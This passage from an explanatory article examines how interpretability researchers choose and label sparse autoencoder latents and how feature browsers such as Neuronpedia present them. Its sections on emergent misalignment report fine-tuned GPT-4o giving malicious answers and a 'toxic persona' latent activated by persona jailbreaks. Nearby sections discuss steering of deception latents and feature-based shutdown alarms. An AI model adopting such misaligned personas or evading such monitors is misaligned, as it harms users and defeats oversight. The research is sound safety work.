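The researchers also had to choose among latents for the same subject. At least three other latents in the same dictionary respond to Arabic script, and two others respond to base64. The researchers mainly studied whichever latent was most active. They were also particularly pleased with the base64 latent because they had found a base64 neuron in an earlier model, so their choice reflected interest as well as convenience.

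In the 2023 report, unlike the others, Bricken and colleagues published every latent from all 90 dictionaries they trained. They invite readers to sort the latents at random and judge an unbiased sample. For the report, a rater who didn't know which units were latents and which were neurons scored a wider sample. They also published 25 texts annotated with all the latents active on each token, so readers can see latents that might not have been picked for display.

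Readers who browse will find many latents too mundane to highlight. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context. Bricken and colleagues say they were struck by how many there were.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Eight months later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published a much larger dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, using the TopK design and two changes to training that prevent latents from dying. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary, so the researchers had about 15 million live latents to choose from.

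Gao and colleagues mostly report measurements over many latents, and they single out no GPT-4 latent by name in their main text. Readers can look at GPT-4 latents in a public viewer, which also covers dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model. In the acknowledgements, they thank a colleague, Cathy Yeh, for "explorations in finding features", but they don't describe these explorations in the main text.

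One of these measurements addresses descriptions of latents that are too broad. Gao and colleagues report that many of their latents show quickly recognisable patterns in a random selection of firing texts, but warn that this can create an "illusion" of interpretability. They take an example from earlier OpenAI work on neurons, in which one unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covers every "stop" gets a high score. The word is present whenever the unit fires, but the unit stays silent on most uses of it. Top-activating examples can't reveal this mistake, because they all contain "stop". Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

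To test descriptions in both directions, they used an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph, which builds a description automatically:

1. Take up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires.
2. For each, find the shortest ending that still makes the latent fire at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace tokens in that ending with blanks to see which ones matter, and treat the rest as wildcards.
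4. Test the resulting pattern on new text.

A pattern's precision is the share of its matches on which the latent fires, and its recall is the share of the latent's firings that it matches. Gao and colleagues illustrate the results with example texts for two latents. The pattern for one has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Reports rarely print a failure beside a success. The second latent may still be meaningful, because the method can only capture simple patterns of words.

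Another measurement resembles Anthropic's prompt searches. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising base64 text or telling whether a person is alive, and found the latent that best predicted the answers to each. On GPT-4, these latents gave better predictions than single positions in the residual stream. But the test picks the best of as many as 16 million latents for each task, so it shows that some latents are useful, not that most are. The researchers acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model ought to have.

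They described ordinary latents more frankly in their list of limitations than in the main results. They wrote that a large share of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that a latent still responded to unrelated things. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this.

### From 2.1 million latents to one "toxic persona"

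OpenAI's best-known showcased feature came a year later, from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had used this term for their finding that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code (further training on a small dataset), gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then used an SAE to find what had changed inside the model.

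They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. Then they ran 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. For each latent they calculated

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i(M_D) - \bar f_i(M)$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation across the tokens of the test conversations. A latent with a large $\Delta_i$ fires much more after the bad training than before it. The researchers averaged this rise over nine misaligned models and used the result to rank and number the latents, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

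A rise in a latent's activation doesn't show that the latent causes the bad answers, so the researchers tested for causes in the next stages by steering. They added each latent's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and counted how often the model then gave misaligned answers.

| Stage | What the researchers kept | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | Everything | about 2.1 million |
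| Comparison of models | The largest rises after fine-tuning | 1,000 |
| First steering test | The most misaligned answers, with every latent steered at the same strength | 40 |
| Second steering test | The most misaligned answers, with the strength adjusted for each latent | 10 |
| Headline feature | The strongest effect | 1 |

In the first steering test, the added vector was 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. In the second, the researchers tried 15 strengths for each latent and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Without that limit, a latent could have ranked highest just by making the model's output incoherent.

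The steering tests changed which latent Wang and colleagues showcased. When they compared the two models, nine latents had risen more than #10, but none of those nine is among the final ten.

They interpreted and named the ten latents only after applying these filters. They call #10 "toxic persona", and several of the others concern sarcasm, satire or bad advice. The list also includes "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which a search for striking labels would probably have skipped. Because the researchers show all ten, a reader can see that some of the strongest latents for steering a model towards harm have no obvious connection to it.

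The evidence for "toxic" in the name "toxic persona" differs from the evidence for "persona". For "toxic", Wang and colleagues looked at the ordinary web text that activates the latent most strongly. The passages they print include two wartime airmen chatting cheerfully about firing on houses, and a news story about awards for the worst sexist remarks of the year. The words that the latent's direction promotes most include "killing" and "executions". With the latent turned up, the model answers like a comically evil character.

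For "persona", they ran a proper test. They collected 15,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and used another model to identify those that tell the chatbot to adopt a rule-breaking character. A random prompt of this kind activates the latent more strongly than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. The second comparison matters more because it shows that the latent doesn't just respond to harmful requests in general.

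The researchers used the same 44 questions to pick the ten latents and to measure their effects, so a latent picked partly by luck would have an inflated published score. Steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned models behave better, which is evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. The researchers don't report steering results for latents drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary, so readers can't tell how rare it is for a latent to push GPT-4o into misaligned answers at these strengths.

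Wang and colleagues note that they had an unfair advantage because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for. To see how much this helped, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. The other six came 316th or lower, with two outside the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know what was wrong could find the four most important latents by reading through the top hundred. Recognising them as the cause would be harder, since the steering tests also depend on knowing which behaviour to measure.

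Wang and colleagues' evidence that the toxic persona latent controls emergent misalignment comes from synthetic bad advice and insecure code. Some models they fine-tuned on text written by people also gave a few misaligned answers, but the latent wasn't very active in them. The researchers suspect that this is a different effect, linked to models becoming less coherent.

### Choosing latents by their labels

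*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a follow-up from August 2026, also compared models but relied more on written explanations of the latents. In each subject area, the researchers took the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then picked from these by hand using the explanations. Among latents that rose, they prioritised those whose explanations mentioned jailbreaks, uncensored personas, harmful content, deception or a mocking tone. Among those that fell, they preferred refusal, safety guidance and empathy. They also favoured latents that appeared in the rankings for several subject areas.

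Choosing latents by their labels is a sensible way to find candidates quickly, since earlier work had shown what to expect. But it can't provide independent evidence that personas are what changes in a misaligned model, because latents with other labels were less likely to be chosen. "First person narrative", one of the ten latents that survived OpenAI's steering tests, would probably not have been chosen this way.

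Labels matter even more in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The researchers found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often describe having an experience after a prompt tells them to focus on their own focusing. To find out whether these reports were role-play, they used SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, through the interpretability company Goodfire.

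The paper's only account of the selection is that the researchers "identified a set of deception- and roleplay-related features". It doesn't give the size of the dictionary, the number of latents they looked at, or the rule for including one. They show results for six latents, which they call representative. The labels include "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The paper doesn't print the passages on which these latents fire.

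The researchers gave Llama the prompt about focusing on focus, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. In each trial, they picked two to four latents at random from their set and either suppressed or amplified them together. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials with the latents suppressed, and in 16% with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were only playing a conscious character, amplifying latents for deception and role-play should produce more claims of experience, but it produced fewer. They write that, taken at face value, this suggests that the models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience". They don't claim that any current model is conscious.

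Every step from the numbers to that conclusion assumes that the labels correctly describe what the latents do in this conversation. A latent labelled "deception" may fire on stories about deception, as Anthropic's secrecy latent fires on passages about black-ops missions. Amplifying it could then make the model talk about pretence without making its answer any less honest.

With the latents amplified, Llama described itself in some of the printed answers as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and called its words "a fabrication of awareness". Amplification may have made words like "illusion" and "fabrication" more likely, and that alone could well lead the model to say no. The answers also fit the researchers' reading, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

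Berg and colleagues tried to check what the latents do by steering them while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama was truthful on 44% of the questions with the latents suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and it was more truthful under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. This is the paper's best evidence for the labels. However, TruthfulQA measures accuracy, and steering can make a model less accurate by damaging it. The figures also don't include an unsteered model, so they don't show whether suppression made Llama more truthful than usual.

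The researchers also answer the objection that they had merely switched off Llama's training to deny being conscious. They argue that the model never claimed experience, whether the latents were suppressed or amplified, when it had been writing about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or had received no earlier prompt. They also argue that steering didn't make the model produce other content that chatbots learn to avoid, such as violent or sexual material. Average scores for such content mostly stayed near the bottom of a five-point scale. Toxicity was the main exception, at 1.00 with the latents suppressed and 2.05 with them amplified, although Berg and colleagues see no systematic effect. They accept that they can't rule out some interference with the training.

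These checks change the prompt or the question but steer the same group of latents. None of them keeps the prompt and question fixed and steers random latents, or latents with unrelated labels, equally hard. If many of those also turned yes into no, the labels would explain very little. Without that comparison, the result shows only that a particular group of latents affects Llama's answer after a particular prompt. Any conclusion about honesty rests mostly on the labels.

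### Choosing prompts instead of latents

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) selected prompts and studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, answered them. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to stand in for the model's MLP neurons and has 30 million latents across all layers. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on the way to the answer. The latents they show are those that appear in the graphs they chose to present.

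| Report | What the researchers chose from | Filter | Shown in detail | Evidence about unpicked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 3,636 latents | A program can score the text | 4 latents | Every latent published, with a random ordering |
| Gao and colleagues | Dictionaries for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | A good and a bad automatic description | 2 latents | Average scores and a public viewer |
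| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million latents | Rise after fine-tuning, then steering | 10 latents | No random latents in the steering tests |
| Berg and colleagues | Number not given | Labels about deception and role-play | 6 latents | None |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Number of prompts not given | The graph taught the researchers something | Selected case studies | An estimated success rate |

Few reports in this field give a success rate like the one in the last row. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples are the successes, and call them "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They acknowledge that the figure is rough, and it measures whether the researchers were satisfied, not whether the explanations were correct.

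Even a successful case is heavily edited. In one, the model completes a sentence by naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers removed the nodes and links that contributed little to the answer, then grouped related latents by hand, so that several latents about Texas became one box marked "Texas". In the resulting diagram, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. The researchers describe such diagrams as subjective simplifications that capture only a small part of what the model does, even in the successful cases.

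The researchers fixed the labels and groups before testing them, to avoid fooling themselves. For the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group, which they had found by running a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A test like this supports the explanation for the chosen prompt much better than the diagram does. But it doesn't show that the prompt is typical, because the researchers ran such tests only after finding a case that interested them.

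For their poetry example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Steering those latents changed the rhyme only when done at the line break. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model hadn't planned the other half or whether none of their 30 million latents captured the plan.

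## What feature browsers display and what they leave out

Readers who want more than a report's own examples can usually use a feature browser. Most browsers give each latent its own page, with a selection of texts, some statistics and often a label. A latent may have fired thousands of times, so the page's designers choose which firings visitors see.

### Browsers from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's 2023 browser covers every latent in the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model. For each latent, it shows texts on which the latent fires at several strengths, the words it makes more or less likely, and how switching it off affects the model's predictions. The researchers set the latent to zero throughout a text, ran the rest of the model, and underlined the tokens that became harder or easier to predict. In one text, switching off the Arabic script feature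 made all the Arabic tokens harder to predict but a full stop easier. Visitors can search the latents, sort them by measures such as highest activation, or put them in random order.

Templeton and colleagues held back some details about Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, for safety and competitive reasons. They left the units off certain plots and used a simplified way of splitting text into tokens. Anthropic hasn't released the model or its dictionary, so readers can't run new text through them. To check the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they can only read the texts that Anthropic stored.

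In June 2024, OpenAI released a viewer for the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the home page highlighted some interesting latents and that an "I'm feeling lucky" button led to a random one. According to a note in the viewer, only 65,536 latents were available, and the texts came from a version of The Pile without copyrighted material, not from OpenAI's training data. If the note refers to the GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents, as its mention of OpenAI's training data suggests, the viewer covered about 0.4% of that dictionary.

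Researchers elsewhere needed similar pages for their own dictionaries, and Callum McDougall, who also co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reproduced Anthropic's page layout in an open-source tool called SAE Vis. Neuronpedia, now the main public browser for open models, adopted the tool. Its 2024 launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, describes pages that combine SAE Vis with a database of texts on which each latent fires. Many dictionaries from unrelated groups therefore appear in a layout that Anthropic designed for a one-layer model.

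### Neuronpedia, from a game to a public archive

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. For a while it was a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he dropped the game and rebuilt the site for people who work with SAEs, with the researcher Joseph Bloom setting the direction. The launch post reported more than 600,000 latent pages and listed only dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

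By March 2025, when Lin made Neuronpedia's code public, the site held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million latents and similar units and more than 50 million explanations. In 2026, its home page lists 40 models, including versions of Google's Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The site's supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

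Many of the dictionaries come from the companies and research groups that trained them, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, Alibaba's Qwen Scope and Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Berg and colleagues steered latents in that Llama model through Goodfire, so if they used the same dictionary, a visitor could look up the example texts that their paper doesn't print. None of the 40 models is a version of Claude, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the best-known showcased features are missing from the browser where they would be easiest to test.

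Over the past two years, Neuronpedia has also added tools other than SAEs. In 2025 it added Circuit Tracer, which draws attribution graphs like those of Lindsey and colleagues, and the Assistant Axis, which tracks how far a model drifts from its assistant character. The 2026 additions include the Jacobian Lens, which shows the concepts a model represents at each token, and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into plain English. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

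### Reading one latent's page

A latent's page on Neuronpedia opens with its label, which the site's guide, *SAE Features*, places at the top left. One page about a latent in Llama 3.1 8B opens with "various elements and attributes of software package documentation". The page then names the labelling method and the model that wrote the label (GPT-4o mini), followed by the words "No Scores", which mean that the label has no grade. Below that, it shows similar latents and details of the text sample.

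Someone who reads the label first is likely to treat the example texts as a test of it. The top-activating texts are usually the clearest evidence on the page, but they show only what makes the latent fire hardest, not whether the label still fits when the latent fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled texts from across the whole range of activation strengths. They had found that many neurons seem to have one meaning in their top examples but several when weaker examples are included.

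A histogram of how often a feature fires at each strength helps a visitor judge how unusual the top texts are. If nearly all the firings are near zero, the top texts come from a small minority of them. The histogram's scale depends on the strongest firing in the sample, so one outlier can distort it. If one firing were twice as strong as any other, all the rest would fall in the lower half of the range.

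Neuronpedia's "Activations Density" is the share of tokens on which a latent fires. For one latent from a dictionary of 16,384, the page lists 0.483%. The text sample behind that page has 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. If the rate applies to that sample, the latent fired about 23,000 times, and a page that displayed 50 of those firings would show about one in 450.

The same page also lists the words that the latent promotes and suppresses. These lists describe the latent's output, not the text that makes it fire. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the browser calculates them from

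$$w_{i,t} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the direction that the model uses to score token $t$ as the next token. A large positive value means that the latent raises the score of that token. The top entries for this latent are "concept", "concepts", "notion" and "idea", with values up to 1.36. The suppressed list consists mostly of unrelated fragments in several languages, none lower than −0.53. Here the promoted words are informative and the suppressed ones look like noise.

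The promoted words are most useful when the firing texts are ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing. A reader can infer little from "the" alone, but the latent promotes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", which makes its role clearer. In a one-layer model, the list of promoted words captures most of a latent's effect because little computation follows. In a deeper model, later layers can strengthen, cancel or redirect the effect, so the list shows only part of it.

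Everything described so far depends on the sample of text that the site's developers ran through the model. Bloom said, in reply to a question below the launch post, that they used random samples from the model's training dataset. Sample sizes vary a great deal. The Llama page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, while a newer Neuronpedia page, for a latent in Gemma 3, draws on 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in the smaller sample and about 122 times in the larger one. The Gemma sample consists of conversations with chatbots, which were missing from the texts used for Anthropic's 2024 labels.

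Visitors can test a latent on text beyond the stored sample by typing their own. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the developers built this live test because top-activating examples can mislead. The site's guide demonstrates it on a latent called "Measurement". A visitor might try "twelve metres of rope", then "twelve angry men", then "a very long rope", and the results could quickly show that the label is too broad or too narrow. But a few sentences can't show how often the label is wrong in ordinary text, and visitors will mostly think of cases related to the label they have just read.

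The steering tool lets visitors clamp a latent themselves, with settings for strength and randomness, and read the model's altered answer.

### Where the labels come from

Neuronpedia first generated automatic labels for SAE latents with a method OpenAI had developed for neurons. The site showed the top-activating texts to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 and asked what the latent was about. Newer methods still rely on strong firings but add other information. The method in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* attempts to copy how Anthropic labelled latents for its attribution graphs. It gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest firing, the token on which it occurs, and the ten words the latent most promotes. In May 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, Lin's modified version of OpenAI's method also began to include promoted words and to discourage openings such as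 "phrases related to". The method in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* asks for a short label and leaves more to the labelling model's judgement.

Since the labels come from the strongest firings, a label can be expected to fit the top texts below it. A visitor who finds that they match has checked whether the labelling model can summarise, but hasn't learned much about the rest of the latent's activity.

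Adding promoted words can also lead to labels that mix what activates a latent with what it makes the model write next. A labelling model could label the latent for "the" in mathematical writing "mathematical nouns", which describes the words that follow rather than the token on which the latent fires. Short labels can also be ambiguous. The Gemma 3 latent's label, "the key idea", could refer to that exact phrase, to sentences that state a main point, or to words that introduce one.

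Labels are now very cheap, which helps explain why there are so many. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the lowest price, less than a tenth of a cent per latent, researchers can label a whole dictionary, but no person could check more than a small fraction of the labels.

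Some Neuronpedia labels have a score out of 100, which also comes from a language model, and visitors can vote on labels or write their own. The meaning of a score depends on the texts used to calculate it. Bricken and colleagues criticise OpenAI's method of grading neuron labels on a mixture of random texts and those that activated the neuron most strongly. A typical latent does not fire on almost all random text, so a label can score well just by separating very strong firings from none. This helps to explain how a description covering every "stop" could score highly in OpenAI's neuron example, although the neuron fired only at the end of phrases like "don't stop".

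To test their own labels, Bricken and colleagues had Claude use each one to predict a latent's activity on 60 texts of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per latent. Half of the texts came from across the latent's range of activation strengths, and the researchers corrected for the resulting excess of texts on which it fires. They also tested whether Claude could use a label to identify the words the latent promotes. Half of the words Claude saw were promoted and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons. The labels are therefore informative but far from complete descriptions of what latents do.

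Neuronpedia's launch post described its automatic explanations as "not currently amazing", and a later post on its blog acknowledged that automatic labelling often fails to describe a latent accurately.

### Five texts from every strength

Many browsers also show weaker firings to try to offset the influence of the top texts. Anthropic's researchers divide the range between zero and a latent's highest recorded activation into intervals of equal width and sample texts from each. Bricken and colleagues used 11 intervals for their ratings. This is much better than showing only the strongest firings, but it can still give a false impression of how common those firings are.

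If a latent fires 10,000 times in a sample of text, its page in the feature browser shows 50 texts, five from each of ten equal parts of the range of activation strengths.

| Part of the range | Firings | Share of all firings | Share of the page | Page share ÷ firing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 20 | 0.2% | 10% | 50 |
| Middle eight tenths | 3,980 | 39.8% | 80% | about 2 |
| Lowest tenth | 6,000 | 60% | 10% | about 0.17 |

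The page shows the strongest firings 50 times as often as a proportional sample would, and the weakest a sixth as often. In a random sample of 50 firings, about 30 would come from the lowest tenth of the activation range, and there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing any from the highest tenth.

This matters when a visitor counts how many texts fit the label. Suppose that the label fits every text above the lowest tenth and none within it. On the page, 45 of the 50 texts fit, which is 90%. Among all the latent's firings, only 4,000 of 10,000 fit, which is 40%. To get the right figure, a reader would need to weight each interval by its share of the firings:

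$$p = \frac{c_1}{C}\,p_1 + \frac{c_2}{C}\,p_2 + \dots + \frac{c_{10}}{C}\,p_{10}$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of firings in interval $k$, $C$ is the total, and $p_k$ is the share of texts in that interval that fit the label.

In his 2024 *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben, who had worked on SAEs himself, suggested that Anthropic's feature browser print each interval's share of the firings beside it, for instance "Subsample Interval 2 (0.4% of activations)". He was objecting more broadly to naming features after their top texts, and without these numbers he had to estimate from a graph how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly. Adding them would take almost no work, since a browser that can draw the histogram already has the counts.

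Huben also contrasted equal-width intervals with deciles, which each contain a tenth of the firings. Deciles would give a fairer picture of the typical firing but would show few of the strongest ones. In the example above, the lowest six deciles would fall within the lowest tenth of the range, and only 20 of the 1,000 firings in the top decile would come from the highest tenth. A visitor would need many more than five texts from the top decile to see how the latent behaves when it fires most strongly.

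There is a reasonable argument for giving strong firings extra space. A reader who replied to Huben pointed out that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and suggested weighting each firing by its strength. But that weighting alone wouldn't justify the equal-width display here. The lowest tenth of the activation range has 300 times as many firings as the highest. If each firing has the strength at the middle of its tenth, a firing in the highest tenth is 19 times as strong as one in the lowest, so the lowest tenth still has about 16 times as much total activation.

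Even with the counts, five texts give only a rough estimate for an interval. If none of the five weak texts fits the label, the true share that fits could plausibly be as high as 45%, which in the example would raise the label's overall fit from 40% to 67%. Printing each interval's share of firings would let readers weight the intervals correctly, but they would still want more texts from the intervals that contain most of the firings.

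### How visitors reach a latent

Few visitors arrive at a latent by chance, and the way they find it affects what they are likely to think of the dictionary.

Many users will search by label. Neuronpedia lets them search over 50 million latents and other vectors by the meaning of their explanations. A search for "deception" returns latents that a language model has described in similar terms. It misses latents with vague or mistaken labels and can't return unlabeled ones. Berg and colleagues' set of deception and role-play latents depended on labels in much the same way. Because the results all have labels that fit the query, they can make a dictionary seem neater than it is.

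Visitors can also enter a passage and see which latents fire on it most strongly. This works like Anthropic's search with a single prompt and also tends to return latents for punctuation or particular words. It depends less on labels, since latents appear in the results because they fire on the passage. Visitors may also notice latents whose labels don't fit the passage.

Sorting a list also biases which latents readers see. When Lin first uploaded Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries in 2024, he told Bloom that the site listed the latents in each layer by top activation. Someone reading from the top would see the strongest-firing latents first and might never reach the weaker ones.

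Shared lists and links from papers usually lead to latents that somebody already found interesting. On Neuronpedia, users can bookmark latents, collect them in lists and comment on them. Each latent has its own web address, and a link posted on Slack or Twitter shows a preview image. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, it invited people to try an interactive demo on Neuronpedia. A reader who follows a link from a paper can examine the showcased latent more closely than the paper allows, but the authors still chose that latent. The page also lists similar latents, which tend to be on related subjects.

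Viewing latents at random is the best protection against all of this. Neuronpedia has a "Jump to Random" button, and the "Prev" and "Next" buttons on a latent's page lead to the neighbouring numbers in the dictionary. A latent's number normally has nothing to do with its meaning, so a run of consecutive latents is a fairly good substitute for a random sample. A random jump across the whole site is harder to interpret. If every latent is equally likely to come up, a dictionary of 131,072 latents will appear eight times as often as one of 16,384.

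Even people who browse features at random are selective about which ones they share. The most interesting latent Willison had found in OpenAI's viewer seemed to respond to a mixture of divine approval, patients telling a doctor about their medicines, and news reaching the Admiralty. No report would choose to showcase this latent unless something links the three. But he mentioned it because it was odd, so it is no more representative than the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

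### How well people judge latents from these pages

No controlled study seems to have tested how accurately visitors judge latents from browser pages. Such a study could show one group the label and top texts and another a proportional sample of firings, then ask both to predict whether the latent fires on new passages. The existing evidence mostly compares labels with one another. EleutherAI reports that explanations from language models are similar to those from people. This suggests that the models can summarise well, but a person and a model who read the same top texts can easily make the same mistake.

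Bloom plotted latents from GPT-2 small that respond to days of the week, using labels based on their top-activating examples. In a comment on the plot, he noted that these latents also tend to fire on several different days, with different strengths. A label such as "Monday" could therefore describe the strongest texts correctly and still mislead a visitor about when the latent is active.

Sometimes even the top texts don't make the important pattern visible. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary has three latents that fire on base64. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, which a careful visitor could discover from the highlighted tokens. The third followed no obvious rule. The researchers got a clue from one of the tokens it fired on most strongly, "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. When they decoded the top texts, they found that this latent fires on base64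 that contains readable text, while the top texts for the other two contained none. Someone reading the page would see only apparently meaningless strings, and "base64" would seem an adequate label for all three latents.

The blind rating in the 2023 report comes closest to testing human judgement. Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw samples from the whole activation range, so his ratings don't show what a visitor would conclude from a label and a few top texts. He was also the only rater, and an expert who had helped build the dictionaries. Still, the stronger intervals fitted his interpretations better than the weaker ones, so a name based on strong firings may describe weak firings less well.

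## Whether a feature's name fits all the text it fires on

The blind rating in Anthropic's 2023 report suggested that a name based on a feature's strongest firings describes its weak firings less well. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested this on the four features that open their report: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They used a language model as the judge because no short program can tell whether a passage is about neuroscience.

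### Specificity from the strongest firings to the weakest

For each feature, the researchers took roughly 1,000 firings from the SAEs' training text. They asked Claude 3 Opus to score how well the feature's description fitted the text at each firing.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature has nothing to do with the passage, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | The feature is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words |
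| 2 | The feature is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude to score how well text matched the names of four features, and a number of examples were also checked by hand. The paper plots how often each score occurred at each activation strength. For all four features, Claude judged the text highly consistent with the name at high strengths, and the scores fell as the firings got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest firings are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions.

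Templeton and colleagues offer five possible explanations for the decline:

1. The strength of a firing may represent how confident the model is that the concept is present.
2. The feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks in the case of the bridge.
3. The SAE may not separate concepts as cleanly as the researchers would like.
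4. The directions of different features aren't exactly at right angles, so activity that belongs to one may leak into another.
5. The name may be slightly wrong, and the error may show up more clearly in the weak firings.

If a feature's activation strength represents confidence or closeness to the central case, the name is accurate and the weak firings are weaker instances of the named concept. If weak firings come from poor separation or leakage, some of them are noise. But if the name is wrong, the weak firings are the best evidence of what the feature responds to.

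The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The transit feature, for example, fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues cite the through-holes as a sign that weak firings are often still related to the name. But the through-holes could equally be a sign that the name is too narrow, since "ways through or across something" would cover them as well as the tunnels and wormholes.

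The researchers weren't very worried about the weakest activations, which they didn't expect to mean much. They had found that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

The same decline appears in other dictionaries. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as common. One latent fires most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker firings seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but its weaker firings seem to follow related words rather than the subject. They include "shuttle" in a passage unrelated to space and "enterprise" in the name of the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with one of the shuttles.

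### How much of the bridge feature is about the bridge

Robert Huben's main complaint in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is that many of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's firings are weak. By his reading of Anthropic's chart, Claude would rate the median firing as irrelevant to the bridge. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", and thought it was a good description only at very high strengths, which he put at under 10% of the firings "from an eyeballing of the graph".

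A passage with even a vague connection to the bridge should score a 1, so if Huben read the chart correctly, at least half of the firings are on text with no visible link to the bridge.

Huben argued that someone who wants to steer a model can clamp a feature far above its usual range, where the name fits, but someone who wants an alarm, such as one that shuts an AI down when the code error feature fires too much, has to deal with every firing. A low threshold would cause false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors. Huben gives no figures for the code error feature, so he is extrapolating from the bridge feature when he claims that it fires on many things that aren't errors.

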